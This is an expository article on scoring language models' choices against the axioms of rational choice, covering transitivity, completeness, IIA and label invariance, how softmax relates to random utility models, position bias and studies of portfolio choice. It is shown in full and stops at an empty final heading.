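# Measuring how closely language models' choices satisfy the axioms of rational choice

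## Rational choice axioms and what counts as a language model's choice

Decision theory is the study of how a chooser's preferences and beliefs should fit together. Its basic tools are axioms, short formal conditions such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, one can describe that person as maximising a numerical quantity called utility, even if the person never thinks about such a number. Economists have tested people against these axioms for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have summarised the results as scores, usually a number between 0 and 1 for each axiom.

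The practical reason to score models' choices against the axioms is that people now delegate decisions to models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, list negotiation, lending and household saving among these decisions. They point out that if a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a trading partner can drain money from the person the model acts for.

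### Preferences and utility

A preference relation compares options two at a time. A ≽ B means that the chooser finds A at least as good as B. The chooser strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

Philosophers and economists disagree about what this notation stands for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while the "revealed preference" tradition in economics treats preference as the choice behaviour itself. Work on language models mostly follows the economists. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) attributes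 preferences to a model only in the sense that its behaviour looks as if an ordering had produced it. This sense is enough for the axioms, which concern only the pattern of comparisons.

### The seven axioms

*Completeness* requires that for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Someone comparing two investment portfolios can usually rank them or call them equal, but the same person may have no answer when asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

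*Reflexivity* requires that A ≽ A. A diner likes a bowl of soup exactly as much as that same bowl of soup. Completeness already implies this (it is the case where B is A), but the axiom matters when one option can appear under two names, as when a diner orders the "soup of the day" but turns down the "tomato soup" from the same pot.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a failure with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less. This "money pump" is the best-known argument for transitivity, though it assumes that she will keep paying for swaps regardless of what happened before. Some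 violations of transitivity also seem reasonable. For example, a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar might be offered a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

*Monotonicity* requires that A ≻ B if A has at least as much as B of every desirable feature and more of one. For example, most tenants prefer a flat with an extra room when the rent and the street are the same. Applying the axiom requires an outside standard of what is desirable, and the axiom is partly an assumption about taste. Buchanan and Foster apply it to portfolios, where the dominant option has a higher expected return and a lower risk, but concede that rationality alone does not require anyone to choose that option. A consistent chooser who enjoys risk might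 choose the other portfolio.

Continuity and independence concern gambles. Write pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1 the chooser is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1−p. Many people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped, which carries a very small chance of death, even though they think no odds would make them risk their lives for $10. A related version without gambles requires that if one option changes gradually from worse than B to better than B, it must pass through a point where it is exactly as good as B. Buchanan and Foster use that version for portfolios.

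*Independence* means that for any C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Someone who would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. People often break this rule, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Suppose there are 100 lottery tickets. Option one pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose option one. But if both options lose the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets, option one pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and option two pays $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to option two. This violates independence because only a part common to both options has changed.

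*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) has a confusingly similar name and a different subject. It is about menus, meaning the sets of options on offer, and it requires that adding C to a menu leave the relative odds of A and B alone:

P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), if a café's customers order coffee twice as often as tea, they should still do so after the café adds juice, even though sales of both may drop. Choices can violate IIA without being irrational. For example, a second brand of tea will probably take more customers from the first brand than from coffee. IIA is the only one of the seven axioms defined directly on choice probabilities, while the rest are defined on preferences.

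### What the axioms guarantee

For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent a preference relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Such a utility is ordinal, meaning that its numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to 1, 2, 300. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two even gambles, one between options with utilities 2 and 4 and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the options but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

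John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what further conditions justify averaging utilities. If preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a utility function for which the chooser always ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The converse also holds. These utilities represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, comparing the utilities of two travellers, or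 two language models, requires further assumptions.

Neither theorem involves monotonicity or IIA. Monotonicity narrows down which utility function a chooser has, and IIA restricts how choice probabilities change from one menu to another. A model could score poorly on IIA and still rank every option consistently.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that if a model's choices satisfy axioms that are both necessary and sufficient for a theory, no further test of the same data could show that the choices violate the theory. Andrews also cautions that some axioms, including continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options, so no finite set of answers can refute them without extra assumptions.

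### From logits to a choice

A language model continues text one token at a time, taking each token from a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words and single characters. Buchanan and Foster, for example, get a choice from a model with a prompt that describes two portfolios, such as an Option A with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and an Option B with 12% and 20%. The prompt asks for a reply of A or B only and ends with the words "I choose Option", so the next token counts as the model's choice.

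To produce that token the model first computes a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator controls. Finally a random draw picks one token according to these probabilities. Suppose the logit of "A" is 2, the logit of "B" is 1, and everything else is negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks A every time. None of this changes which option has the higher logit, only how reliably that option wins. (Economists have long used the same formula for noisy human choice.)

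A model's "choice" on a given menu is a probability distribution, and a single answer is one draw from it. Researchers can only estimate such probabilities in human subjects by asking the same question repeatedly, but they can read them directly from many models. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this for five models by stopping before the random draw, so an identical prompt always returned identical probabilities. They acknowledge that treating the first token's probabilities as the model's preference is an assumption, and other researchers have found that models can reach different conclusions when they write out reasoning before answering.

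### All-or-nothing axioms, graded data

Apart from IIA, the axioms are defined for preferences that either hold or do not, but the data are percentages. For example, a model might choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60%, and C over A 60%. The transitivity axiom alone does not determine whether this pattern is a violation.

That depends on how often the model must choose one option over another to count as preferring it. The usual threshold is more than half the time, and by that standard the model has a cycle and fails. Transitivity at this threshold is called *weak stochastic transitivity*, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out. If the threshold is 90%, the model has no preference among the three options, and the researcher has to decide whether that is a pass or a failure. Wasson and colleagues count it as a failure. They also show that a chooser who draws one of several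 transitive rankings at random each time could produce exactly these percentages. Of their 60 sets of moral comparisons, collected from five models, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50% threshold, but only 8 did at 90%.

Whether a language model satisfies completeness depends on how the axiom is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preference is just choice, and the chooser must choose, then completeness holds automatically. Buchanan and Foster instead require the model's answer to be one of the options on the menu with probability one. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, so no ordinary model can meet that standard at any temperature above zero.

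Indifference is also hard to observe. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle. A researcher cannot tell from one purchase whether the shopper preferred red or was indifferent, and a researcher who allows unlimited indifference can explain any pattern of single choices. A model's choice probabilities help, since a split near 50–50 suggests indifference. But a model will almost never split exactly 50–50, so conditions that require exact indifference can hold only approximately.

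### Axiom, score and test

Researchers use adherence scores to measure how closely a model's choices satisfy an axiom, and these scores are easy to misinterpret. A score is a matter of degree, whereas the axiom itself either holds or fails. A statistical test does something else: it compares the observed departure from the axiom with what chance alone would produce if some noisy version of the axiom were true.

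Scores do not always match the axioms they are based on. For example, Andrews points out that the standard index for budget choices can equal 1, a perfect score, even when the choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

Chawla and colleagues' study of transitivity uses a score that measures departures from a stricter condition than transitivity. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They ordered each triple of options by average win rate, then checked whether the top option beat the bottom one at least as often as it beat the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beat the bottom. The score is the average deficit over all triples. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 65% of the time, the deficit is 0.15, because the condition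 requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. This triple has a deficit even though it contains no cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each more than half the time.

Even a chooser with a single ranking would show some deficit by chance in a finite sample, so the researchers simulated data from a chooser with one underlying ranking plus random noise and checked how often the simulated deficit was as large as the real one. The real deficits were too large to be explained by chance in nearly every combination of model and task, and remained so when the researchers held the wording and order of the prompts fixed. This is good evidence against one ranking with simple noise. By itself, it does not show how often the models' majority choices form cycles, though the researchers did find some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive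 before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

A test of this kind also assumes that answers are sampled. When researchers read the probabilities directly from the logits, there is no sampling noise, so any departure reflects how the model responds to those prompts, though it might not persist if they were reworded.

Distinguishing the three explains why recent papers on transitivity can seem to contradict one another. Buchanan and Foster report average transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1.000 for twelve models, whereas Wasson and colleagues report that 24 of their 60 sets fail even at the 50% threshold. Differences in the models and subject matter surely explain part of the gap, but so does the way the sets are scored. Each of Wasson and colleagues' sets contains 35 triples of moral principles, and the whole set fails if any one triple fails. If every triple independently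 had a 98% chance of passing, about half of such sets would still fail.

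## How an experiment turns a model's answers into data that can be scored

Before counting cycles, an experimenter has to decide which options to offer a model, how to ask for a choice and how to record the answer. Each decision can change the score. Buchanan and Foster describe their decisions in enough detail for a reader to follow the experiment from the first prompt to the final data. Their experiment covers every axiom on the list except independence.

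### Choosing between portfolios

In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models. Seven (two Gemma models, two Llamas, two Qwens and a Ministral) are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and inspect their parameters. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run only on hosted services. None reasoned before answering, because the protocol treats the first token of the reply as the choice. This requirement limits which models can take part, and some were already old. For example, the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024.

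Every option is a portfolio described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. Expected returns run from 2% to 18% in steps of one point, and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five. This gives 17 × 10 = 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. In the main experiment, only the numbers in the prompt change. Each prompt goes to the model in a fresh session, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The temperature stays at 1.

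The researchers put the words "I choose Option" at the start of the model's reply for open-weight models, and at the end of the user's message for hosted models. Differences between the two groups' results could therefore come partly from where these words appear.

Each axiom has its own menus, except completeness, which uses all the two-option menus:

| Axiom | What the menus contain | Prompts per open-weight model |
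|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every two-option menu in the experiment | 7,786 |
| Label invariance (reflexivity) | The same portfolio under both labels | 170 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other | 680 |
| Transitivity | The three pairs from each set of three portfolios | 1,080 |
| Continuity | Portfolios along a path between two endpoints, each against a fixed reference | 660 |
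| IIA | A pair, then the same pair plus a third portfolio worse than both | 930 |

A triad is a set of three options compared in pairs, the smallest set on which transitivity can fail. Each triad needs six prompts, because it has three pairs and the researchers show each pair in both orders, so the 1,080 transitivity prompts are enough for 180 triads. For hosted models, they cap each test at 400 menus or triads to save money.

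Portfolios suit this kind of experiment because the researcher knows which one is better on both attributes and can construct a portfolio halfway between any two others. Researchers can't do this with moral dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, grouped by how severe human raters had found them, and the ratings within a group still differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale. Transitivity can be tested in either setting because it needs only options that a model can compare in pairs. A test of continuity also needs intermediate options, and nobody can write a sentence exactly halfway between a betrayal and a desecration. However, results from portfolios may not carry over to other kinds of choice, as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge.

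### Softmax as a random utility model

Economists often model human choice by supposing that a person adds a random shock to the utility of each option and then picks the option with the highest total. This is a *random utility model*. Buchanan and Foster prove that a softmax draw has exactly the same probabilities as one version of this model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Let uᵢ be the logit of token i and τ the temperature, and define

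Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, where a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The claim is that token i has the highest U with exactly its softmax probability.

To see why, hold εᵢ fixed. Token i beats token j if εⱼ is less than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of beating every other token is the product of these separate probabilities:

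∏ⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−exp(−εᵢ − (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ))

The next step is to average this product over all possible values of εᵢ. Substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) reduces the average to a simple integral:

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

The sum includes token i itself, which contributes 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula. For the earlier example of logits 2 and 1 at temperature 1, K is 1.37 and 1/K is again 73%.

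Economists can read a language model's logits directly instead of inferring utilities from its choices. But the equivalence between logits and utilities does not show that the model has stable preferences, because it holds for any logits, including those of a model that picks labels for absurd reasons. Within a single prompt, each token has one logit, so the ranking must be transitive. Informative tests of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore compare different prompts to check whether the same utilities could explain the answers to all of them.

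To connect logits to utilities, Buchanan and Foster assume that

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

where Vᵢ is the utility of option i, and ζ is a constant that depends on the prompt and cancels out when two options in the same menu are compared. The *scale parameter* κ is the number of logits that one unit of utility is worth in a given model. They assume that it stays the same from prompt to prompt. In their units, one extra unit of utility is equivalent to one percentage point of expected return. They estimate κ at 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B) and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B). With a one-unit advantage, Gemma would choose the better portfolio about 81% of the time and Llama about 51% of the time.

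Choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of κ to the temperature τ. If a provider does not disclose the temperature, an experimenter cannot tell from sampled answers whether a model has a small κ or is running at a high temperature.

### Reading probabilities and sampling answers

Most of the scores start from a *log-odds gap*, the logarithm of the ratio of two options' choice probabilities. At temperature 1, this equals the difference between their logits. For an open-weight model, one run of the network gives the exact gap. Several tokens can represent the same label, such as a capital A with or without a space before it, and Llama 3.1 has seven tokens that count as A. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of these tokens before computing the gap.

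Some hosted services return the log-probabilities of the few most likely first tokens. Wasson and colleagues got the top five from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the top eight from Grok and the top twenty from Gemini. If the list includes both labels, it is enough to calculate the difference between their logits, because subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the softmax denominator. In every model in the experiment, the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average. If a label were missing from the list, the experimenter would know only an upper limit on its probability.

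When a service returns no probabilities, researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster did this for the Claude and GPT models, on the grounds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exposes log-probabilities. They used 20 draws per menu for label invariance and monotonicity, 25 for transitivity and continuity, and 50 for the three-option menus in the IIA test. For Gemini, one query per menu was enough in these tests. Wasson and colleagues left Claude out because it does not provide the probabilities they needed, but they did read them from GPT-5.2. Some of the sampling error in Buchanan and Foster's GPT results may therefore have been avoidable.

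### Errors from a small number of draws

If a model has a 55% chance of choosing A over B on each draw, a researcher who records the majority answer from 25 draws has about a 31% chance of getting the preference backwards. That risk falls to 6% if the model's chance of choosing A is 65%, and to about 0.3% if it is 75%. Getting the risk below 5% in the 55% case takes around 270 draws.

These errors can make a model's preferences look cyclic when they are not. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 55% of the time, its underlying preferences have no cycle, but the majorities from 25 draws per pair will form one about 21% of the time. A lower transitivity score for a sampled model could therefore mean only that more of its pairs were close to 50–50.

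Close pairs are still worth including when the aim is to estimate utilities. Buchanan and Foster point out that the information in each draw is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. This is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.01 for a pair that splits 99 to 1, so repeating a question adds little information when the model is already known to choose the same portfolio nearly every time.

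If a model never picks option A in 50 answers, the estimated log-odds gap is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Such counts are probably common. When one portfolio was better on both attributes, the open-weight models' gap averaged 6.1 after correction for position. At a gap of 6, the weaker option has a probability of about 0.25%, so 50 answers would not include it 88% of the time.

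Buchanan and Foster do not give a rule for converting these counts into a log-odds gap. A common remedy in statistics is to add half a count to each option, which turns 0 out of 50 into log(0.5/50.5), or −4.6. But true gaps of −6 and −9 would usually both come out as −4.6, and one stray answer for A would change the estimate to −3.5. These errors matter for IIA, where the score depends on how much the gap changes between two menus. They don't affect the scores for monotonicity and transitivity, which use only the direction of the gap, or the utility estimates for the hosted models, which Buchanan and Foster fit directly to the counts by maximum likelihood.

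### Mirrored menus

Language models often show position bias, a tendency to choose a particular label or place in the list regardless of which option is there. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster show each pair of portfolios a second time as a *mirrored menu*, with the portfolios swapped between the labels.

Let v be the advantage, in logits, that portfolio X has over portfolio Y because of its content, and let b be the bonus for whichever portfolio is labelled A and comes first. When X is A, the gap between A and B is v + b. When Y is A, it is −v + b. The *position-corrected gap* is half the difference between the two presentations:

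Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror) = ½[(v + b) − (−v + b)] = v

For example, suppose the gap is 1.5 when X is A and 0.5 when Y is A. The model answers A with 82% probability in the first case and 62% in the second. The corrected gap is 0.5 in favour of X, and the position bonus is 1.0, half the sum of the two gaps.

This removes any bonus that stays the same when the two portfolios swap places. It removes both a bias towards the letter A and a bias towards the first position, but cannot distinguish them because A always comes first. It also works when the bonus differs between menus, because each pair gives its own estimate of b. Buchanan and Foster found such a difference in Qwen 3 (8B), which favoured the first option by an average of 0.3 logits over one set of menus and the second by about 1.0 over random sets drawn from the same grid.

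The correction fails if the bonus depends on which portfolio comes first. Suppose coming first is worth 1.0 to the safer portfolio and 0.4 to the riskier one. Half the difference, 0.3, will then look like a preference for safety. Two presentations are not enough to detect this error, because any two gaps can be split into a preference v and a bonus b.

A corrected gap also leaves out the position bonus, which still affects the answer a user gets from asking a model once. To measure how often the bonus determines the choice, Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs for which an open-weight model chose the same position in both presentations. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both attributes. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. For Llama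 3.1 (70B), the last figure was 59%. Position bias does little harm when the user values the options almost equally, but the user may have a clear preference even when the model is nearly indifferent.

Wasson and colleagues also present each pair in both orders, but they score the orders separately so that the effect of position stays visible. In a sampled experiment, showing both orders also doubles the number of draws. If there is no position bias, going from 25 draws in one order to 25 in each reduces the risk of recording a 55% preference backwards from 31% to about 20%, with a tie in another 9% of cases.

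### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a passage of text before it gives its answer, and the probabilities of A and B depend on what that passage contains. If r stands for a possible passage, the overall probability of choosing A is

P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A given r)

Reading the logits after one passage gives only P(A given r), which tends to be close to 0 or 1 because the passage has usually determined the answer by then. Estimating P(A) requires sampling many complete passages, which takes far more compute than sampling single tokens.

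In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt needs only one run. The model must answer A, B or Indifferent. They score the proportion of cases that satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. To test completeness, they ask each question twice, with the options swapped the second time. Across several model families, models with reasoning switched on scored consistently higher than models without it.

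Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but it doesn't show how close the model came to choosing differently. Its answer may also differ from the one that most sampled passages would end with.

Tak and colleagues include passages of the models' reasoning to illustrate how they reason, but the passages also suggest that "Indifferent" can mean uncertainty about the question instead of equal preference. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B argued at length that "Indifferent" might be correct because an AI cannot receive money, and speculated about whether the user was testing it, before it answered B. Asked about $100 today or $105 tomorrow, the same model answered "Indifferent" after failing to settle on an interest rate.

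Buchanan and Foster ran a smaller check with four open-weight models, which they told to explain their reasoning before choosing. Position bias was larger with reasoning than without it in all four. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 (8B), from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 (8B) it also changed direction, from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second. Part of the increase could reflect more decisive choices in general, because κ rose as well. But the bias is still larger in all four models when it is divided by κ to convert it to percentage points of expected return. In Llama, the first position was worth about 4.5 points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it.

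The two findings are compatible. Prompting an ordinary model to explain itself is different from switching on a trained reasoning mode. The questions also differ. Many of Tak and colleagues' questions have a clear best answer, and Buchanan and Foster found that position matters least for such questions. It would be useful to run trained reasoning models on closely matched portfolios, with enough sampled passages to estimate the probabilities.

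### Consistent choices and correct answers

In their tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues tell the model that its goal is to maximise its monetary gain. One prompt offers a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. Given that goal, the gamble is the correct choice when p is above 50% and the wrong one when p is below. A model that fails might have unstable preferences, or it might have made an arithmetic mistake.

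Some benchmarks consist entirely of questions with correct answers. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 abilities, from addition to game theory, and tests 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from hand-made templates, and human validators judged 98.5% of a sample of 2,450 valid. The basic score is accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. A second score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from the model's accuracy, then divides the difference by the accuracy of random guessing, so 75% on two-option questions becomes 0.5.

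STEER illustrates transitivity with a question in which someone prefers tennis to a run and a run to a swim, and must choose between tennis and a swim. The correct answer is tennis. Such questions test whether a model can apply transitivity to preferences given in the prompt. A model could answer them all correctly and still choose in cycles among portfolios, and a model with a perfectly stable ranking could misread the questions and get them wrong.

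Where the axioms do not determine the correct answer, Raman and colleagues set it by assuming that utility is proportional to money, which makes the correct chooser indifferent to risk. They use this assumption as a simple reference point and do not claim that it always holds. A model that consistently avoided risk could therefore lose marks on STEER while satisfying every axiom. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models avoid risk to some extent.

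STEER also gives one of its abilities a misleading name, "independence", which it defines as keeping the same preference between two options when a third becomes available. In its example, a shopper choosing between two phones hears about a third that costs more than the first and has lower quality. This is not the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It is close to IIA, but it concerns which option is preferred, not the exact odds of choosing one over the other.

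The best of the 14 models in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, did well on easy questions but no better than chance from the ninth of thirteen difficulty levels upwards. Later models improved on this kind of test. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 58 topics in supply and demand. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored highest on every topic tested, while other models often worked backwards from the answer choices instead of solving the problem. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) is broader and takes its tests from established questionnaires in several fields.

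Questions with an answer key can also leak into training data. STEER-ME includes a system for generating new questions partly for this reason. People can also train models on the questions deliberately. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a project on further training existing models, lists about 600,000 STEER questions among its data sources. A portfolio menu that trades return against risk has no correct answer to memorise, although a developer can still train a model to choose consistently.

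## Scores for completeness, label invariance and monotonicity

Buchanan and Foster score completeness, label invariance and monotonicity on one pair of portfolios at a time. They compute their other three scores by comparing a model's answers across several menus. All twelve models get a perfect score for monotonicity, and most score close to 1 for completeness and close to 0 for label invariance.

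### Completeness

The completeness axiom requires that, of any two options, the chooser finds at least one as good as the other. Buchanan and Foster's *completeness index* is the total probability that a model gives to the labels on the menu:

C = P(A) + P(B)

Suppose the token after "I choose Option" is A with probability 50%, B with probability 26%, and something else with probability 24%. The index is 0.76, as it would be if A and B had 38% each or if A had the whole 76%. The index depends only on how often the model gives one of the requested answers, so a program that printed "A" in reply to every menu would score 1.

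*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), in which models fill in a symptom questionnaire, calls the same sum "option mass" and uses it to measure how completely a model complied with the answer format, which is a better description of what the number means.

Eight of the twelve models score at least 0.996. The exceptions are Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.970), Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.964), Llama 3.1 8B (0.902) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.758). The index does not seem to measure how well a model can rank portfolios. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest score, but it preferred the better portfolio whenever one was better on both attributes, and it was the only open-weight model with a perfect transitivity score.

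Llama 3.1 70B gives about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B. Changing the prompt did not fix this. The score was 0.763 with a compact layout and 0.670 with more neutral wording. Buchanan and Foster note that some models learn to format their answers in markdown, which uses asterisks to make text bold. A model that begins with an asterisk may well be about to write "A", in which case it has ranked the portfolios but started with the wrong character.

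The missing probability could also belong to other replies, which all lower the index in the same way but have different implications for the axiom. "They are equally good" satisfies completeness, because indifference counts as a ranking, while "I cannot compare them" violates it. "Neither" is ambiguous, since someone can rank two bad investments and want neither. A refusal to give financial advice is not evidence about the ability to rank.

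Reading the whole reply would distinguish these cases. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the full text of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the two often did not match, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal was likely. The cue "I choose Option" probably reduces this problem by leaving the model little to write except a label. For hosted models, Buchanan and Foster use the share of sampled answers that their software recognizes as a valid label, so those scores also depend on how loosely an answer can be worded and still be recognized.

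A model can score high on completeness even if its preferences are incomplete, because the prompt gives it no way to report that it can't rank the options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. Qwen 3 8B, which has a completeness index of 1.000 on portfolios, mostly answered "Depends". Llama 3.1 models still mostly picked a side in concrete dilemmas, although the two tested on portfolios have the lowest completeness scores there.

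The tasks are too different to compare directly. Ranking privacy against truthfulness is harder than ranking two portfolios, and "Depends" is a sensible answer to such an abstract question. Still, willingness to answer in the requested format is clearly different from having a ranking to report.

Forcing a choice can also make a reasonable chooser look inconsistent, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music. If she has to give an interviewer an answer, she may say medicine one day and music the next. The interviewer will record a change of mind, although she never preferred either career.

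### Two other completeness scores

Tak and colleagues test completeness by presenting the options in each question in both orders. A model passes if it selects the same option both times, and fails if it calls the options incomparable or changes its answer with the order. This test is closer to the axiom because a model cannot pass just by answering in the right format, so a program that always printed "A" would score 0.

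However, the score treats position bias as incompleteness. If a model slightly prefers one portfolio but always picks whichever comes first when the two are close, it fails even though it has a ranking. It is also unclear whether answering "Indifferent" both times counts as a pass. The axiom allows indifference, but Tak and colleagues define the score as the proportion of questions on which the model consistently selects the same option.

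In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measure completeness by a model's average confidence in its preferences, after combining its answers to both orderings of each pair. They tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world and found that larger models were more decisive. They treat this as a sign of emerging completeness, but caution that decisive preferences could still be random. The bigger problem is that indifference lowers the score, even though a model that splits 50–50 between two equally good options satisfies the axiom.

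### Label invariance

To test reflexivity, the requirement that an option be at least as good as itself, Buchanan and Foster show the same portfolio under both labels and calculate

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

This *label-invariance index* is twice the less likely label's share of the two labels' combined probability. It is 1 if the labels are equally likely and approaches 0 as one label's share approaches 100%. If a model divides its answers 60–40, the index is 0.8.

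At temperature 1, the index can also be written in terms of the log-odds gap g between the labels. If A is the likelier label, P(A) is exp(g) times P(B), so

R = 1 − (exp(g) − 1) / (exp(g) + 1) = 2 / (1 + exp(g))

Qwen 3 14B scores 0.001. Setting R to 0.001 gives exp(g) = 1,999, a gap of about 7.6 logits, at which the model picks its favoured label 1,999 times out of 2,000. The score is an average over many menus, and because of the formula's shape, the average gap must be at least this large. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score, 0.836, which corresponds to a gap of 0.33 and a split of about 58–42. Gemma 4 has the lowest score of the open-weight models, 0.000 to three decimal places. The five hosted models all score between 0.000 and 0.072.

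Sampling lowers some of the hosted models' scores. If a model chooses each of two identical portfolios with probability 0.5, 20 draws will usually not split 10–10, and its average score will be about 0.82 instead of 1. This effect cannot explain scores near 0, but it would matter in a comparison with an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose score comes directly from its logits.

The scores also depend on wording and layout. Ministral 3's score rises from 0.088 to 0.725 when the same portfolios appear in a compact layout, and Gemma 2's falls from 0.797 to 0.173 under the more neutral wording, so neither model's score describes a fixed property of that model.

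The index is stricter than the reflexivity axiom. It tests whether a model that is indifferent between two options picks each half the time, which follows from Buchanan and Foster's random utility model but not from reflexivity. A model that breaks ties in a regular way therefore fails the index, even if it satisfies the axiom. For example, a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical cans of soup does not think the left can is better, so she satisfies reflexivity, but she would fail the index.

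### Position bias when the options differ

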